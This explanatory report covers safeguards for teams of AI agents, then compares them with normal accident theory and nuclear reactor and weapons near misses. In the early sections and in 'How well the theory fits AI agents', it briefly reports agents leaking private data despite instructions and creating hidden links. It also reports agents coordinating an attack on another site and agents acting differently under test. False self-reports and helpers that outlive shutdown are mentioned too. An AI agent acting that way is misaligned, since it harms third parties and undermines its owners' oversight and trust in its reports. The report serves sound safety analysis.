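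Isolation works best when it doesn't depend on the agents' cooperation. In a study by Mireshghallah and colleagues that the framework cites, models that summarised meetings leaked private information about 40% of the time, even when explicitly instructed to protect it. A stronger method keeps the information away from the agent. The agent writes a placeholder such as "customer's address", and a separate program checks the agent's permission before inserting the real address. Rewording messages between agents also blocks many hidden signals, but not all. Neither method helps if the owner overlooks a link, as OpenAI did with its package store.

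Using different models gives less protection than it appears to, as both the AI Village and the tests by Gorbett and colleagues showed. An owner can still use a different model as a checker, but shouldn't count it as an independent check.

Reid and colleagues recommend a staged release that starts with a few agents with limited powers in a sealed environment and adds more as confidence grows. The owner should also introduce faults deliberately, for example by corrupting one agent's output or delaying its reply, and see whether the other agents contain them. This measures the chance that a failure spreads from one agent to another, which most owners would otherwise have to guess. However, results can vary between runs, so each test needs many repetitions, and the resources required rise steeply with the number of agents. The software industry offers firmer support for releasing updates in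 stages, as CrowdStrike began doing with its update files after the 2024 failure.

A switch on each agent is not enough to stop a group, because the helpers a lead agent created may keep running unnoticed after its owner shuts it down. Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down a lead agent automatically shut down its helpers, and that every agent have a time limit in case the shutdown signal fails.

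Someone also has to notice when the agents should be stopped. If ten agents each ask for approval 30 times an hour, and one person can properly examine 40 requests an hour, the owner must use eight reviewers, slow the agents down, or let harmless requests through automatically. Otherwise the reviewers will tire and approve requests by reflex. Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the requests to measure how many the reviewers catch.

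### When the agents have several owners

Even a form with fixed fields can be misread when it passes between firms. Reid and colleagues describe a coffee order with the quantity 18 and the delivery date 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent orders 18 bags for 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads the order as 18 crates for 3 July. Each agent followed its own firm's rules correctly, so the firms have to agree beforehand on what each field means. Mistakes between firms are also harder to reverse, because neither firm can cancel a completed deal by itself.

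Firms that use the same platform may not know that their AI agents have the same flaw. A firm can't see which model another firm's agent uses unless the platform's rules require disclosure. Disclosure would at least let the platform warn its members if most of them depend on one supplier.

Limits on shared resources need common rules most of all, because a firm that restrains its agents leaves more for the others to take. Reid and colleagues cite a simulation by Piatti and colleagues in which language-model agents shared resources such as a fishery and a pasture. With neutral instructions, the agents usually depleted the resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. The simulation shows the problem is real, but the evidence for quotas comes from human communities. The political economist Elinor Ostrom showed that communities can preserve shared resources if they monitor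 use, enforce quotas and punish repeat offenders more severely.

A platform can also slow or pause all the agents when total use gets too high. Reid and colleagues advise keeping the exact trigger secret so that agents can't exploit it. Secrecy would address the weakness of China's 2016 stock-market rule, which gave investors a reason to sell before a known limit was reached. But it would also make pauses harder for honest firms to plan around.

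Incident reporting has the weakest support of the seven safeguards, although the argument for it is sensible. Public databases mostly record harm that has already become news. They miss the smaller failures that firms find internally and that could warn others in time. Reid and colleagues want a place to collect reports of these failures, but they offer no test of whether such reports prevent later ones.

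When a failure spreads from one firm to another, a firm may be unable to report what happened even if it wants to, because each firm holds only part of the record. Reid and colleagues suggest a shared log in which each firm signs the entries for its own agents. Signing would stop a firm from quietly changing its account later, though it wouldn't prove that an entry was true.

Nobody can write the rules or order a pause on the open web. Reid and colleagues recommend that an agent there start by distrusting every other agent, and that owners develop shared standards voluntarily. Until those standards exist, each owner has to protect its own systems. In the AI Security Institute's tests, for example, the maintainer of a public software project refused malicious code from an agent.

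## Reactor accidents and the theory of normal accidents

Charles Perrow developed the ideas of tight coupling and interactive complexity after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Other researchers have since applied them to aircraft, weapons and AI.

### Three Mile Island, minute by minute

At 4:00:36 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Without that water, the steam generators could not carry enough heat away from the reactor, so the reactor's own cooling water got hotter and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened, as it should have. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the nuclear reaction. Radioactive material in the core still gave off about 6% of the earlier heat, so the core needed cooling.

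Thirteen seconds into the accident, the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open. Emergency pumps had started, but a closed valve on each of their two lines kept the water from reaching the steam generators. A maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that indicated these valves were closed. An operator found the problem after eight minutes. The closed valves had little effect on the outcome, but they distracted the crew while about a hundred alarms went off.

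Two minutes in, falling pressure triggered two large pumps, which poured about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. If the operators had left them running, the accident would have been minor. But the water level was rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, and the operators had learned in training never to let the system fill completely. They switched off one pump and cut the other to under 100 gallons a minute. Soon the water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed water into the tank, so the tank looked full while the reactor was emptying.

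Several other signals misled them too:

| Signal | What the operators concluded | What was happening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The relief valve's light went out | The valve had closed | The power that opened it had gone off, but the valve was stuck |
| The pipe below the valve was hot | The valve was leaking slightly, as usual | Cooling water was pouring out |
| The main pumps shook violently | The pumps might break, so they had to stop | The pumps were taking in steam as well as water |

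Someone closed a backup valve at 6:22 a.m., which stopped the leak after two hours and 22 minutes. By then much of the core was above the water, and more than half of it eventually melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity escaped.

The President's Commission, which investigated the accident, blamed mechanical, human and institutional failures, including poor training. Similar failures had occurred in 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. A relief valve stuck open there, and the operators cut the emergency water because the tank looked full, but they noticed the open valve in time. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that it could happen elsewhere, but the warning never reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

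### Why Perrow expected such accidents

*Accidents, Normal* counts four failures at Three Mile Island and argues that the operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own. Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that complexity makes such failures inevitable and that extra safeguards can add to the complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, for example, a piece of metal that engineers had installed for safety broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

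Perrow also thought that no organisation could be run in a way that suited both complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, only the people close to a fault have a chance of working out what is happening, so they need the freedom to depart from the rules. In a tightly coupled system, an improvised action can do damage before anyone checks it, so someone with a view of the whole plant needs to set the response in advance. The crew at Three Mile Island followed a preset rule that was wrong for their situation, but a crew that ignored its rules whenever a reading looked odd would cause other accidents. Perrow concluded that accidents in such systems are "normal", meaning that they are built into the design, even if they are rare.

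The April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, also began with a safety measure. Operators were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the backup generators started. They ran the reactor at very low power with most of its control rods pulled out, which made it unstable. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the graphite tips of the rods briefly sped up the reaction, and the reactor exploded.

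*Accidents, Normal* does not count Chernobyl, Challenger or the Bhopal chemical disaster as true system accidents, because in each case designers, managers and workers had all made large, avoidable mistakes. Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory applies to very few accidents and defines its terms poorly. If most disasters come from avoidable mistakes, ordinary safety work could prevent more of them than the theory's reputation suggests.

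### Aircraft carriers and air traffic control

Other researchers asked why some dangerous organisations have so few accidents. In 1984 Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began studying air traffic control, power networks and US Navy aircraft carriers. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) judged flight operations at sea to be the most extreme case they had studied.

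Aircraft carriers seemed to have escaped Perrow's dilemma. The Navy has a strict chain of command, but even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. At least three people control the setting of the gear that catches each aircraft. On this view, an organisation can set its goals and training centrally and trust the people on the spot to make decisions, because they have learned to respond in the same way.

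Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. These figures can't show how much of the improvement came from the way crews worked, because they don't allow for the number of flights and the Navy had also improved its ships, for instance by angling the flight decks.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that both schools misjudged the systems they studied. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit the handovers between them, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, so its record does not show that a good organisation can make a tightly coupled system safe. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High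 Reliability Organizations*, point out that junior sailors only have the authority to abort a landing, and that in peacetime a delay does little harm.

Leveson and colleagues are just as critical of Perrow for classing whole industries as complex or tightly coupled. His most dangerous group includes airliners, which seldom crash, but leaves out mining, which has a long record of deaths. Engineers can often choose how tightly to connect the parts of a system, and they have better options than adding backups, such as replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one.

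An accident can also happen without any part failing. The Mars Polar Lander crashed because its software took a signal from the unfolding legs to mean that the spacecraft had landed, and shut down the engines. The legs and the software both worked as specified. The camping shop's pricing and payments agents also did their jobs properly while the shop lost its money.

This criticism matters for AI agents because their owners choose many of the links between the agents. But Leveson and colleagues admit that simple, loosely coupled designs are often less efficient, so an owner may know about the safer design and still reject it.

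### Fukushima and the limits of backups

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast. The plant's emergency diesel generators started as planned. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami some 14 metres high flooded the site, which its owner, TEPCO, had prepared for waves of about six metres. Twelve of the 13 generators stopped supplying power, and three reactors melted down over the following days.

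Some of the twelve generators were still dry but useless, because the water had ruined the switchboards that distributed their power. The thirteenth generator stood on higher ground, used air instead of seawater for cooling, and had a working switchboard. It kept two other reactors safe.

If the generators had failed independently, each with a 1% chance, the chance of a particular twelve failing together would have been one in a trillion trillion. As in the beta-factor model, the real risk was close to the probability of the shared cause, a wave that high. AI agents from different companies that rely on one shared log are in the same position as the dry generators, because an agent that works properly is no help if the log is wrong.

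TEPCO's engineers estimated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but the company had not strengthened the plant's defences by 2011. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that Japan's nuclear governance had encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while companies formally complied with the rules.

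### Why reactor operators inspect each other

The lost warning from Davis-Besse shows what reactor operators could gain by sharing their experience. US operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 to share theirs. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, inspect and grade each plant. The companies' chief executives see the grades, which are not public, and the industry's shared insurer uses them in setting premiums.

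The companies did this largely out of self-interest. After Three Mile Island, every company with a reactor faced public anger and stricter rules, including those that had done nothing wrong. After Chernobyl, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989, which began organising cross-border inspections a few years later. The Fukushima accident in Japan later affected operators abroad too, when Germany decided to close its reactors in response.

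Emergency shutdowns at US reactors became much rarer in the decade after 1979. Inspection probably helped, but regulators also tightened their rules and operators got better training, so the effects are hard to separate.

Peer pressure also has limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In 1987 the government regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and INPO's criticism helped force out the company's leaders only after the shutdown. TEPCO belonged to the international association before 2011, but the association's inspections concentrated on how crews ran their plants rather than on whether the plants could survive a large tsunami.

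AI companies share some of this self-interest, since an accident at one could bring stricter laws for all. But most US electricity companies in 1979 had regional monopolies, so they lost little by showing each other how they worked. AI companies compete for the same customers, which gives them more reason to prefer being inspected by outsiders than by each other's staff.

### How well the theory fits AI agents

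Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, applied both schools to AI when a typical AI system was one component of a larger system that people ran. They proposed rating how well a person could step in after a fault, based on the delay before the AI's output takes effect, how visible the system's state is, how much attention people pay to it, and how easily they can correct it. They rated coupling and complexity separately.

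Failures among AI agents can develop more slowly than a reactor accident. The crew at Three Mile Island had more than an hour to close one valve, while OpenAI had weeks between the first messages in its package store and the attack on Hugging Face. In both cases people saw warnings but didn't understand them, so more time alone might not have helped. The attack itself drew in most of the agents on the message board within hours, which left much less time to respond.

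Agents are in one way less opaque than the reactor at Three Mile Island, because they leave messages and reasoning in ordinary language, while nobody could look inside the reactor's core. But agents can leave too much for people to read, and the investigators of the July attack had to delegate most of the reading to AI. Williams and Yampolskiy also warn that a misleading explanation can be worse than none, citing two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island that contradicted each other. An agent's plausible but false account of its own actions could confuse its owner in the same way.

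Perrow's theory fits best where the links between parts are hidden. Engineers had drawings of every pipe at Three Mile Island and were still surprised by how the parts affected each other. Unlike a reactor's pumps, AI agents can also create new links, as OpenAI's agents did when they turned a package store into a message board.

Agents are usually easier to stop than reactors. A reactor gives off heat and needs cooling long after it shuts down, but a stopped agent gives off nothing comparable, and its owner can often restore files from a copy. But a payment may be impossible to reverse, and on 19 July a later group of OpenAI's agents used material that an earlier group had left behind. Williams and Yampolskiy give a low correctability rating to any system that cannot operate without its AI, which implies that agents will become harder to stop as firms come to depend on them.

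Failures are also much easier to rehearse with AI agents than with reactors. Operators cannot melt down a real reactor for practice, and the crew at Three Mile Island had never met the combination of faults it faced in training. An owner of AI agents can copy a whole team, make one agent fail and repeat the test many times. But the copy contains only the links the owner knows about, and the agents may behave differently if they realise they are being tested.

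Perrow's dilemma may be easier to manage with agents too. On aircraft carriers, anyone can stop a landing but not everyone can order one, and the same rule would suit a team of agents. In July, one OpenAI agent treated another's "GO" as permission to attack. If agents could tell each other to stop but could not authorise each other to act, that message would not have counted as permission. However, the rule would cause more false alarms, and an attacker who controlled one agent could halt the whole team.

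### Faults that begin before the system runs

Both Perrow and the high-reliability school focus on organisations that already operate a dangerous system. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) argues that many military software accidents begin years earlier, when contractors design the software with little advice from the people who will use it.

In 1991 an American Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to stop an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and lost about a ten-millionth of a second on each count. After 100 hours, its clock was off by about a third of a second, long enough for a Scud to travel more than half a kilometre. Specialists already had a correction, but they had not treated it as urgent because they didn't expect anyone to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Ding therefore argues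 that the accident was not "normal" in Perrow's sense, and that better habits among the soldiers would not have prevented it.

Ding also examines the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's system correctly showed it climbing. An engineer had argued in the 1970s for a display of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, but the designers didn't include one, so the crew had to work this out from successive readings. The system's tests had also been unrealistic, because crews could guess roughly when and where the next mock attack would come.

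These cases don't rule out the older theories. Ding accepts that one accidental Patriot attack on a US aircraft fits Perrow's theory well, because the radars of nearby batteries together produced false missile tracks that would have been hard to foresee. Ding's argument still applies to any firm that buys its AI agents from a supplier. The camping shop could not have fixed the decimal comma error, but its supplier might have caught it by asking a European customer to try the update first.

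*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) looks at the AI companies themselves. The normalisation of deviance occurs when people break a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and the breach gradually becomes normal practice. At Three Mile Island, for example, one procedure required operators to close the backup valve if the pipe below the relief valve reached 130°F, but a small leak had kept the pipe close to 200°F for some time. When the relief valve stuck open, the crew had already learned to ignore high temperatures in that pipe, which were the best sign that the valve was open.

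Barkett and colleagues describe four conditions that encourage this drift: pressure to produce, confidence from past success, information that doesn't reach the people who could act on it, and regulators who become too close to the companies they oversee. They argue that all four are present at leading AI companies. OpenAI's handling of the alert on 27 June could be an example, since the staff on call let the test continue.

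It could also have been an ordinary misjudgement. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is equally consistent with organisations learning under difficult conditions. They chose their historical cases from well-documented disasters, so the cases can't show how often such drift ends harmlessly. They propose testing whether changes to companies' safety policies follow new information about safety, which would suggest learning, or moves by competitors, which would suggest drift.

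### Whether anything could disprove the theory

Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, give two reasons why Perrow's theory seems impossible to disprove, one of which is that a clean record never rules out a future accident. If each plant of a certain type has a serious accident once in 1,000 years on average, a single plant has a 95% chance of running for 50 years without one. The record of 400 such plants would be far more informative, since together they should average one accident every two and a half years. But Perrow's theory gives no accident rate to compare with the record.

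The other reason is that the answer depends on what counts as the system. The faulty CrowdStrike file was a simple component failure for one laptop, but it set off a cascade that lasted days for Delta Air Lines as a whole.

In a passage that Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow admits that he may have judged some systems to be loosely coupled because they had few accidents, which would make the argument circular. He suggests testing the theory on systems he did not use to develop it. Leveson and colleagues would go further and classify each system by its design before looking at its accidents.

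Silvast and Kelman would keep teaching the theory even if it is a truism, because designers still act as though it were false. That is a good reason to use the theory as a checklist, but not as a forecast. Williams and Yampolskiy cite a practical reply by Shrivastava and colleagues that an inevitable accident hardly matters if it is likely to happen long after the system has shut down.

AI agents could provide a test of Perrow's theory, which reactors never did. A researcher could give many copies of one team the same job, add unexpected links to some, remove the pauses for checking from others, and do both to the rest. If Perrow is right, the teams with both changes should fail more often than the two separate effects would predict. The experiments on team structure come closest so far. They compared teams with and without extra links between workers, but nobody varied how quickly a fault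 could pass between agents.

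## Accidents and false alarms with nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (Sagan, 1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory against that of the high-reliability school. He searched formerly classified US archives for accidents and close calls with nuclear weapons.

Nuclear forces must always be ready to fire on a valid order and must never fire without one, but these demands conflict. Sagan says that political leaders had asked the military "to do the impossible", in a book passage reproduced in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* (2016). An extra lock or approval makes an accidental launch less likely but slows a deliberate one. Keeping weapons on high alert therefore means deliberately accepting tight coupling. In a 1959 study, engineers at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, called nuclear safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages",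 according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

### How Sagan tested the two theories

Sagan tested Perrow's theory on nuclear weapons, where it seemed likely to fail. The lecture slides *Sagan (The origins of accidents)* list the reasons: no nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident, US leaders made preventing accidents a very high priority, and the armed forces could isolate and discipline their staff in ways that no electricity company could. Secrecy also made failures hard to find.

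Counting near misses could not settle the matter, because something prevented disaster in every one, and an optimist can take a long list of them as proof that the safeguards work. Leveson and colleagues make this point about Sagan's cases, which could show either how lucky the US was or how well it had defended itself. To get around this, Sagan worked out where Perrow's theory predicted trouble, looked there in the archives, and checked whether the methods that the high-reliability school recommends had kept the weapons safe.

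The first two columns of this table follow Sagan's comparison of the theories, which Borrie (2014) reprints in *A Limit to Safety*. The third gives examples from Sagan's chapter in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Sagan and Waltz, 2003):

| Method | Why it should work | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backups | Duplication makes a reliable system out of unreliable parts | A bomber that served as a backup alarm could have caused a false alarm |
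| Discipline | Staff with the same training respond correctly | During the Cuban missile crisis, officers in Montana rigged their missiles so that they could launch them on their own |
| Learning | Organisations correct their mistakes | Someone altered the evidence in Montana to hide it from senior commanders, and US forces repeated risky practices from 1962 in an alert in 1973 |

Sagan found more support for Perrow's theory than he had expected, and added an explanation based on politics inside organisations. Senior officers have a reason to blame an accident on the operator, since firing one person is easier than changing a procedure. Operators know this, so they report as little as they can. Separate commands also want their own equipment and budgets, even where one shared system would be safer. All of this can happen within one country's forces, without an enemy.

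In the same closing passage, Sagan judged that the forces had performed worse than the public knew, but "with more success than we should have reasonably expected".

### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Each was about 260 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013).

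The first bomb went through most of the steps it would have taken over a target. The aircraft pulled out safety pins that the crew would normally have removed as it broke up, and the bomb's generator began to supply power. The parachute opened and the battery started. One switch was still set to "safe", and the bomb landed almost intact.

The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its high-voltage battery never started. The force of hitting the ground turned the indicator on the bomb's switch to "armed", but also damaged the contacts the bomb needed to detonate.

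Parker Jones, who supervised weapons safety at Sandia, reviewed the 1961 accident in 1969. According to The Commercial Dispatch's *Report U.S. came close to nuclear disaster in 1961* (2013), he found that one of the bomb's four safety mechanisms did not work in the air and that two more were disabled at once when the plane broke up, much as the tsunami disabled the generators at Fukushima. The switch was the only remaining safeguard against a detonation.

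People still disagree about how close this came to a nuclear explosion. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary at the time, later attributed the escape to "the failure of two wires to cross". The National Security Archive points out that the first bomb's switch worked as designed, and that the second bomb was not close to detonating, although many accounts describe it as armed. But the same kind of switch had failed in other incidents, so it was partly luck that the safeguard that prevented the explosion was still working.

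### The Vandenberg test, 1962

At the start of the Cuban missile crisis, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles, secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. It then launched the tenth over the Pacific in a scheduled test. Sagan found that nobody in the organisations responsible had thought about how the Soviet Union might interpret this. If Soviet intelligence had learned of the warheads and then detected a launch from the same base, it might have concluded that an attack had begun.

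Arming the missiles was a response to the crisis and the test was routine. The danger came only from doing both at one base in the same few days, which makes the incident a good example of interactive complexity. It is weaker evidence that war was near, because Soviet intelligence may not have known about the warheads, or may have recognised a single missile heading out over the ocean as a test. No American safeguard would have prevented the Soviets from misunderstanding the test, but nobody has shown that they were likely to.

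A few days later, on 28 October, the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) received a warning that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had inserted a test tape that simulated an attack. The officers on duty discovered the mistake only when the expected explosion didn't happen. The warning could have done far more harm if they had been under orders to respond before impact.

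### Thule, 1968: a safeguard that could cause a false alarm

The US had a radar station at Thule, Greenland, to detect Soviet missiles. If the station went silent, commanders would not know whether its communications had failed or a Soviet bomb had destroyed it. NORAD therefore installed sensors at the base that would report a nuclear explosion by radio. The Strategic Air Command wanted to be completely sure, and to control its own source of warning, so it also kept a B-52 circling overhead to see whether the base was still there. The B-52s used for this came from a force kept in the air ready for war, so they carried hydrogen bombs.

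On 21 January 1968, a fire broke out on an American B-52 bomber near Thule Air Base in Greenland after a crew member put cushions near a heating vent. Six of the seven crew survived, and the aircraft crashed on the sea ice several miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its four nuclear bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion, probably because of the bombs' design. Since the late 1950s, engineers had been trying to make sure that a bomb would produce no nuclear yield if its explosives went off at a single point, as they might in a crash.

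Sagan worried about what would have followed a nuclear explosion close to the base. The radar would have gone silent, the sensors would have reported a nuclear blast, and the bomber would have stopped answering its radio. One American accident would have given commanders three signs of a Soviet attack. They would have had good reason to believe them, because having three was meant to make it unlikely that all would be wrong at once. This accident was possible only because the bomber was flying overhead.

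Backups can also make people careless, and three inspectors who each leave the job to the others may do worse than one inspector alone. *On the Brink*, Sagan's review in The American Scholar of a book by the journalist Eric Schlosser, describes how the US Air Force accidentally flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana in 2007. Several people could have checked what the missiles carried, but each assumed that somebody else would.

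The Pentagon stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air after the Thule crash, which happened seven years after the Goldsboro crash (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). But the Strategic Air Command kept planning to fly nuclear-armed B-52s over Thule in future crises.

### The NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. The data came from an exercise scenario that had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would have commanded a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes.

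NORAD then set up a separate site for testing, so that exercises could not get into the live system again. Less than seven months later, on 3 June 1980, its computers showed another massive attack, this time because a chip had failed. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent command posts messages in the same format as a real warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines, but the numbers kept changing and the sensors detected no launches, so officers again concluded that the alarm was false. The fault came back three days later, before engineers had traced it. As Borrie observes, operators may be unable to understand such a failure for a time, even if its cause is trivial.

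These alarms are good evidence for the high-reliability school because the backups worked. The exercise scenario and the chip could put false missiles on a screen but could not make a satellite detect the heat of a rocket. But at Thule, one crash could have affected every source of warning. The difference is whether the event that triggers one alarm can also trigger the others, which counting the backups would not have revealed.

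The separate testing site also shows that NORAD could learn from a mistake. The lesson was narrow, however, and didn't cover the test messages.

### The Soviet alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow received a satellite report that the US had launched a missile, followed by reports of four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He doubted that the US would start a war with only five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new, and ground radars had detected nothing, so he reported the alert as a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for rocket flames.

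Petrov's judgement ended this chain early, but he did not control any missiles. If he had reported an attack, a counterattack would still have required his superiors to believe the report and the country's leaders to order it. A few minutes later, the radars would still have found nothing. So it's an exaggeration to say that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war.

The later stages were not completely independent, though. Soviet leaders seriously feared a surprise attack that autumn, and a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner weeks earlier. The same fear could have made everyone above Petrov more likely to believe the alarm. If three officials each have a 10% chance of accepting a false report, independently of the others, all three accept it one time in 1,000. If a shared fear raises each chance to 50%, that becomes one time in eight.

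Borrie reprints a list of 13 "incidents of near nuclear use" from a 2014 report by the policy institute Chatham House. The list includes the NORAD alarms and Petrov's, but also the 1999 Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan, for which the stated cause is "conflict escalation". So the incidents differ in kind as well as in how close they came to war. The danger in the Kargil conflict came mainly from rivalry. The false alarms had internal causes but could have led to war only because the two sides were enemies, whereas the danger at Goldsboro did not depend on having an enemy once the bomber was in the air.

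### Why the accident counts differ

The Pentagon officially lists 32 accidents involving US nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. Using documents obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, Schlosser found at least 700 significant accidents and incidents, involving about 1,250 weapons, between 1950 and 1968 alone. Borrie writes that Schlosser's full list has thousands of entries.

Most of the gap comes from what each list counts. The official list covers serious events, such as the loss of a weapon, a fire or explosion involving one, or radioactive contamination. Its last entry is from September 1980, when a repairman in a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a socket from a wrench. The American Scholar recounts that the socket fell about 70 feet and pierced the missile, which leaked fuel and later exploded. The warhead landed 200 yards from the silo and did not detonate. The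 longer lists also include lesser mishaps, such as a bomb falling a short distance while a crew is loading it. The crash at Thule involved four weapons, so a list that counts weapons instead of events counts it four times.

Secrecy and poor reporting widened the gap. The 1959 Sandia study used accident data that the armed services provided reluctantly, and it recommended a channel for reporting every accident and incident to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. A mishap that officers hid, as in Montana, would have appeared on neither kind of list. The public knows much less about accidents in other countries. The US accident lists would not normally include false alarms like those at NORAD, because no weapon was damaged or lost.

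### What eighty years without a detonation can show

No country has detonated a nuclear weapon by accident, or launched one by mistake, since the first weapons in 1945. It is natural to conclude that the yearly risk must be tiny. But if the probability of such an event is p each year, and the years are independent, the chance of getting through 80 years without one is (1 − p)⁸⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 3.7%. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the record therefore rules out only risks above 3.7% a year:

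| Yearly probability | Chance of 80 years without an event | Chance of an event in the next 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.7% | 5% | 53% |
| 1% | 45% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 2% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 99.99% | 0.002% |

Suppose someone starts out thinking that the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. The clean record should raise their confidence in the smaller figure from 50% to about 69%. This is some reassurance, but not much, given that the two figures differ by a factor of 10,000.

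The calculation clearly errs in assuming the same risk every year. US bombers no longer fly with hydrogen bombs aboard, and newer weapons have better safety devices, so the risk of an accidental detonation in the US is probably lower today than in 1961. The risk of war from a false alarm may instead rise and fall with political tension. The risk of a full nuclear war is also harder to estimate from the record, because such a war might have left few people to study it, and those able to do so were always likely to find that no such war had happened.

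The risk can also be estimated from accidents. If none of 32 serious accidents led to a nuclear explosion, the same method gives an upper limit of about 9% per accident. With 700 accidents and incidents, the limit drops to 0.4%. The weapons therefore look safer with the longer list, although the armed forces look more careless. Sandia's engineers apparently also saw accidents as evidence about the weapons' safety. Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Final switch Goldsboro 1961* (2013) describes a Sandia video about the Goldsboro accident, which mentions that later accidents provided plenty of further data.

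The 700 incidents tested the weapons' safety devices to different degrees, and many did not test them at all. In the 1950s, crews often kept the nuclear material separate from the rest of the bomb, so a crash could not have caused a full nuclear explosion. At Goldsboro, however, the nuclear material was already inside both bombs.

### Safeguards, luck or both

Perrow put nuclear weapons among the systems most prone to accidents. Leveson and colleagues object that there has been no accidental nuclear detonation. Their argument has some force, because weapons went through fires, explosions and crashes without a nuclear blast. The switch at Goldsboro, the design of the bombs at Thule and the separate sensors at NORAD all worked as engineers had intended. After Damascus and other accidents, the US also adopted less sensitive explosives and added devices that keep a damaged warhead from firing.

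But these improvements came slowly, often against resistance. The National Security Archive (2022) describes a history of the subject by William Stevens, a former Sandia official. In 1974, Sandia warned that seven weapons systems carried by aircraft needed to be modified or retired. Its staff showed defence officials a board of burned and crushed weapon parts, and some reacted angrily. The defence secretary did not permanently stop the peacetime loading of one type of nuclear missile onto bombers on alert until 1990, after questions from Congress and a report in the *Washington Post*.

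A 2012 reassessment of Sagan's book credited the outcome of the Cuban missile crisis mainly to chance, but also to individuals' good sense and to restraint by people outside the US forces, such as the Soviet pilots who went up to intercept a stray American spy plane. It also argued that leaders' fear of war offers little protection, since an accident can happen without their consent. It concluded that if countries keep having nuclear crises, one of those crises will eventually go wrong.

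That conclusion holds if the risk stays above some fixed level, because even a small yearly probability adds up to near certainty over enough centuries. It may not hold if the risk keeps falling. For example, a risk that starts at 1% a year and halves every decade gives only about an 18% chance of the event ever happening. The reassessment gave a reason to doubt such steady progress: organisations tend to relax their rules and lose funding once a danger seems to have passed. The flight of the six missiles in 2007 fits this pattern.

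Safeguards and luck both played a part, in proportions that varied by case. Engineering deserves most of the credit at Thule, where a violent crash caused no nuclear explosion. At Vandenberg no safeguard was involved, and Goldsboro falls between the two. In each case, the people in charge had believed they were further from disaster than they were. In 1958, less than three years before Goldsboro, a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the probability of an accidental detonation "approaches zero".

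Borrie endorses Sagan's view that the burden of proof should fall on those who say that countries can manage nuclear weapons safely forever. The absence of accidental nuclear detonations so far cannot prove that claim. In the late 1960s, US officials set a standard of no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accidental detonation anywhere in the arsenal. Confirming with 95% confidence that the arsenal meets this standard, from experience alone, would take about three million years without a detonation.

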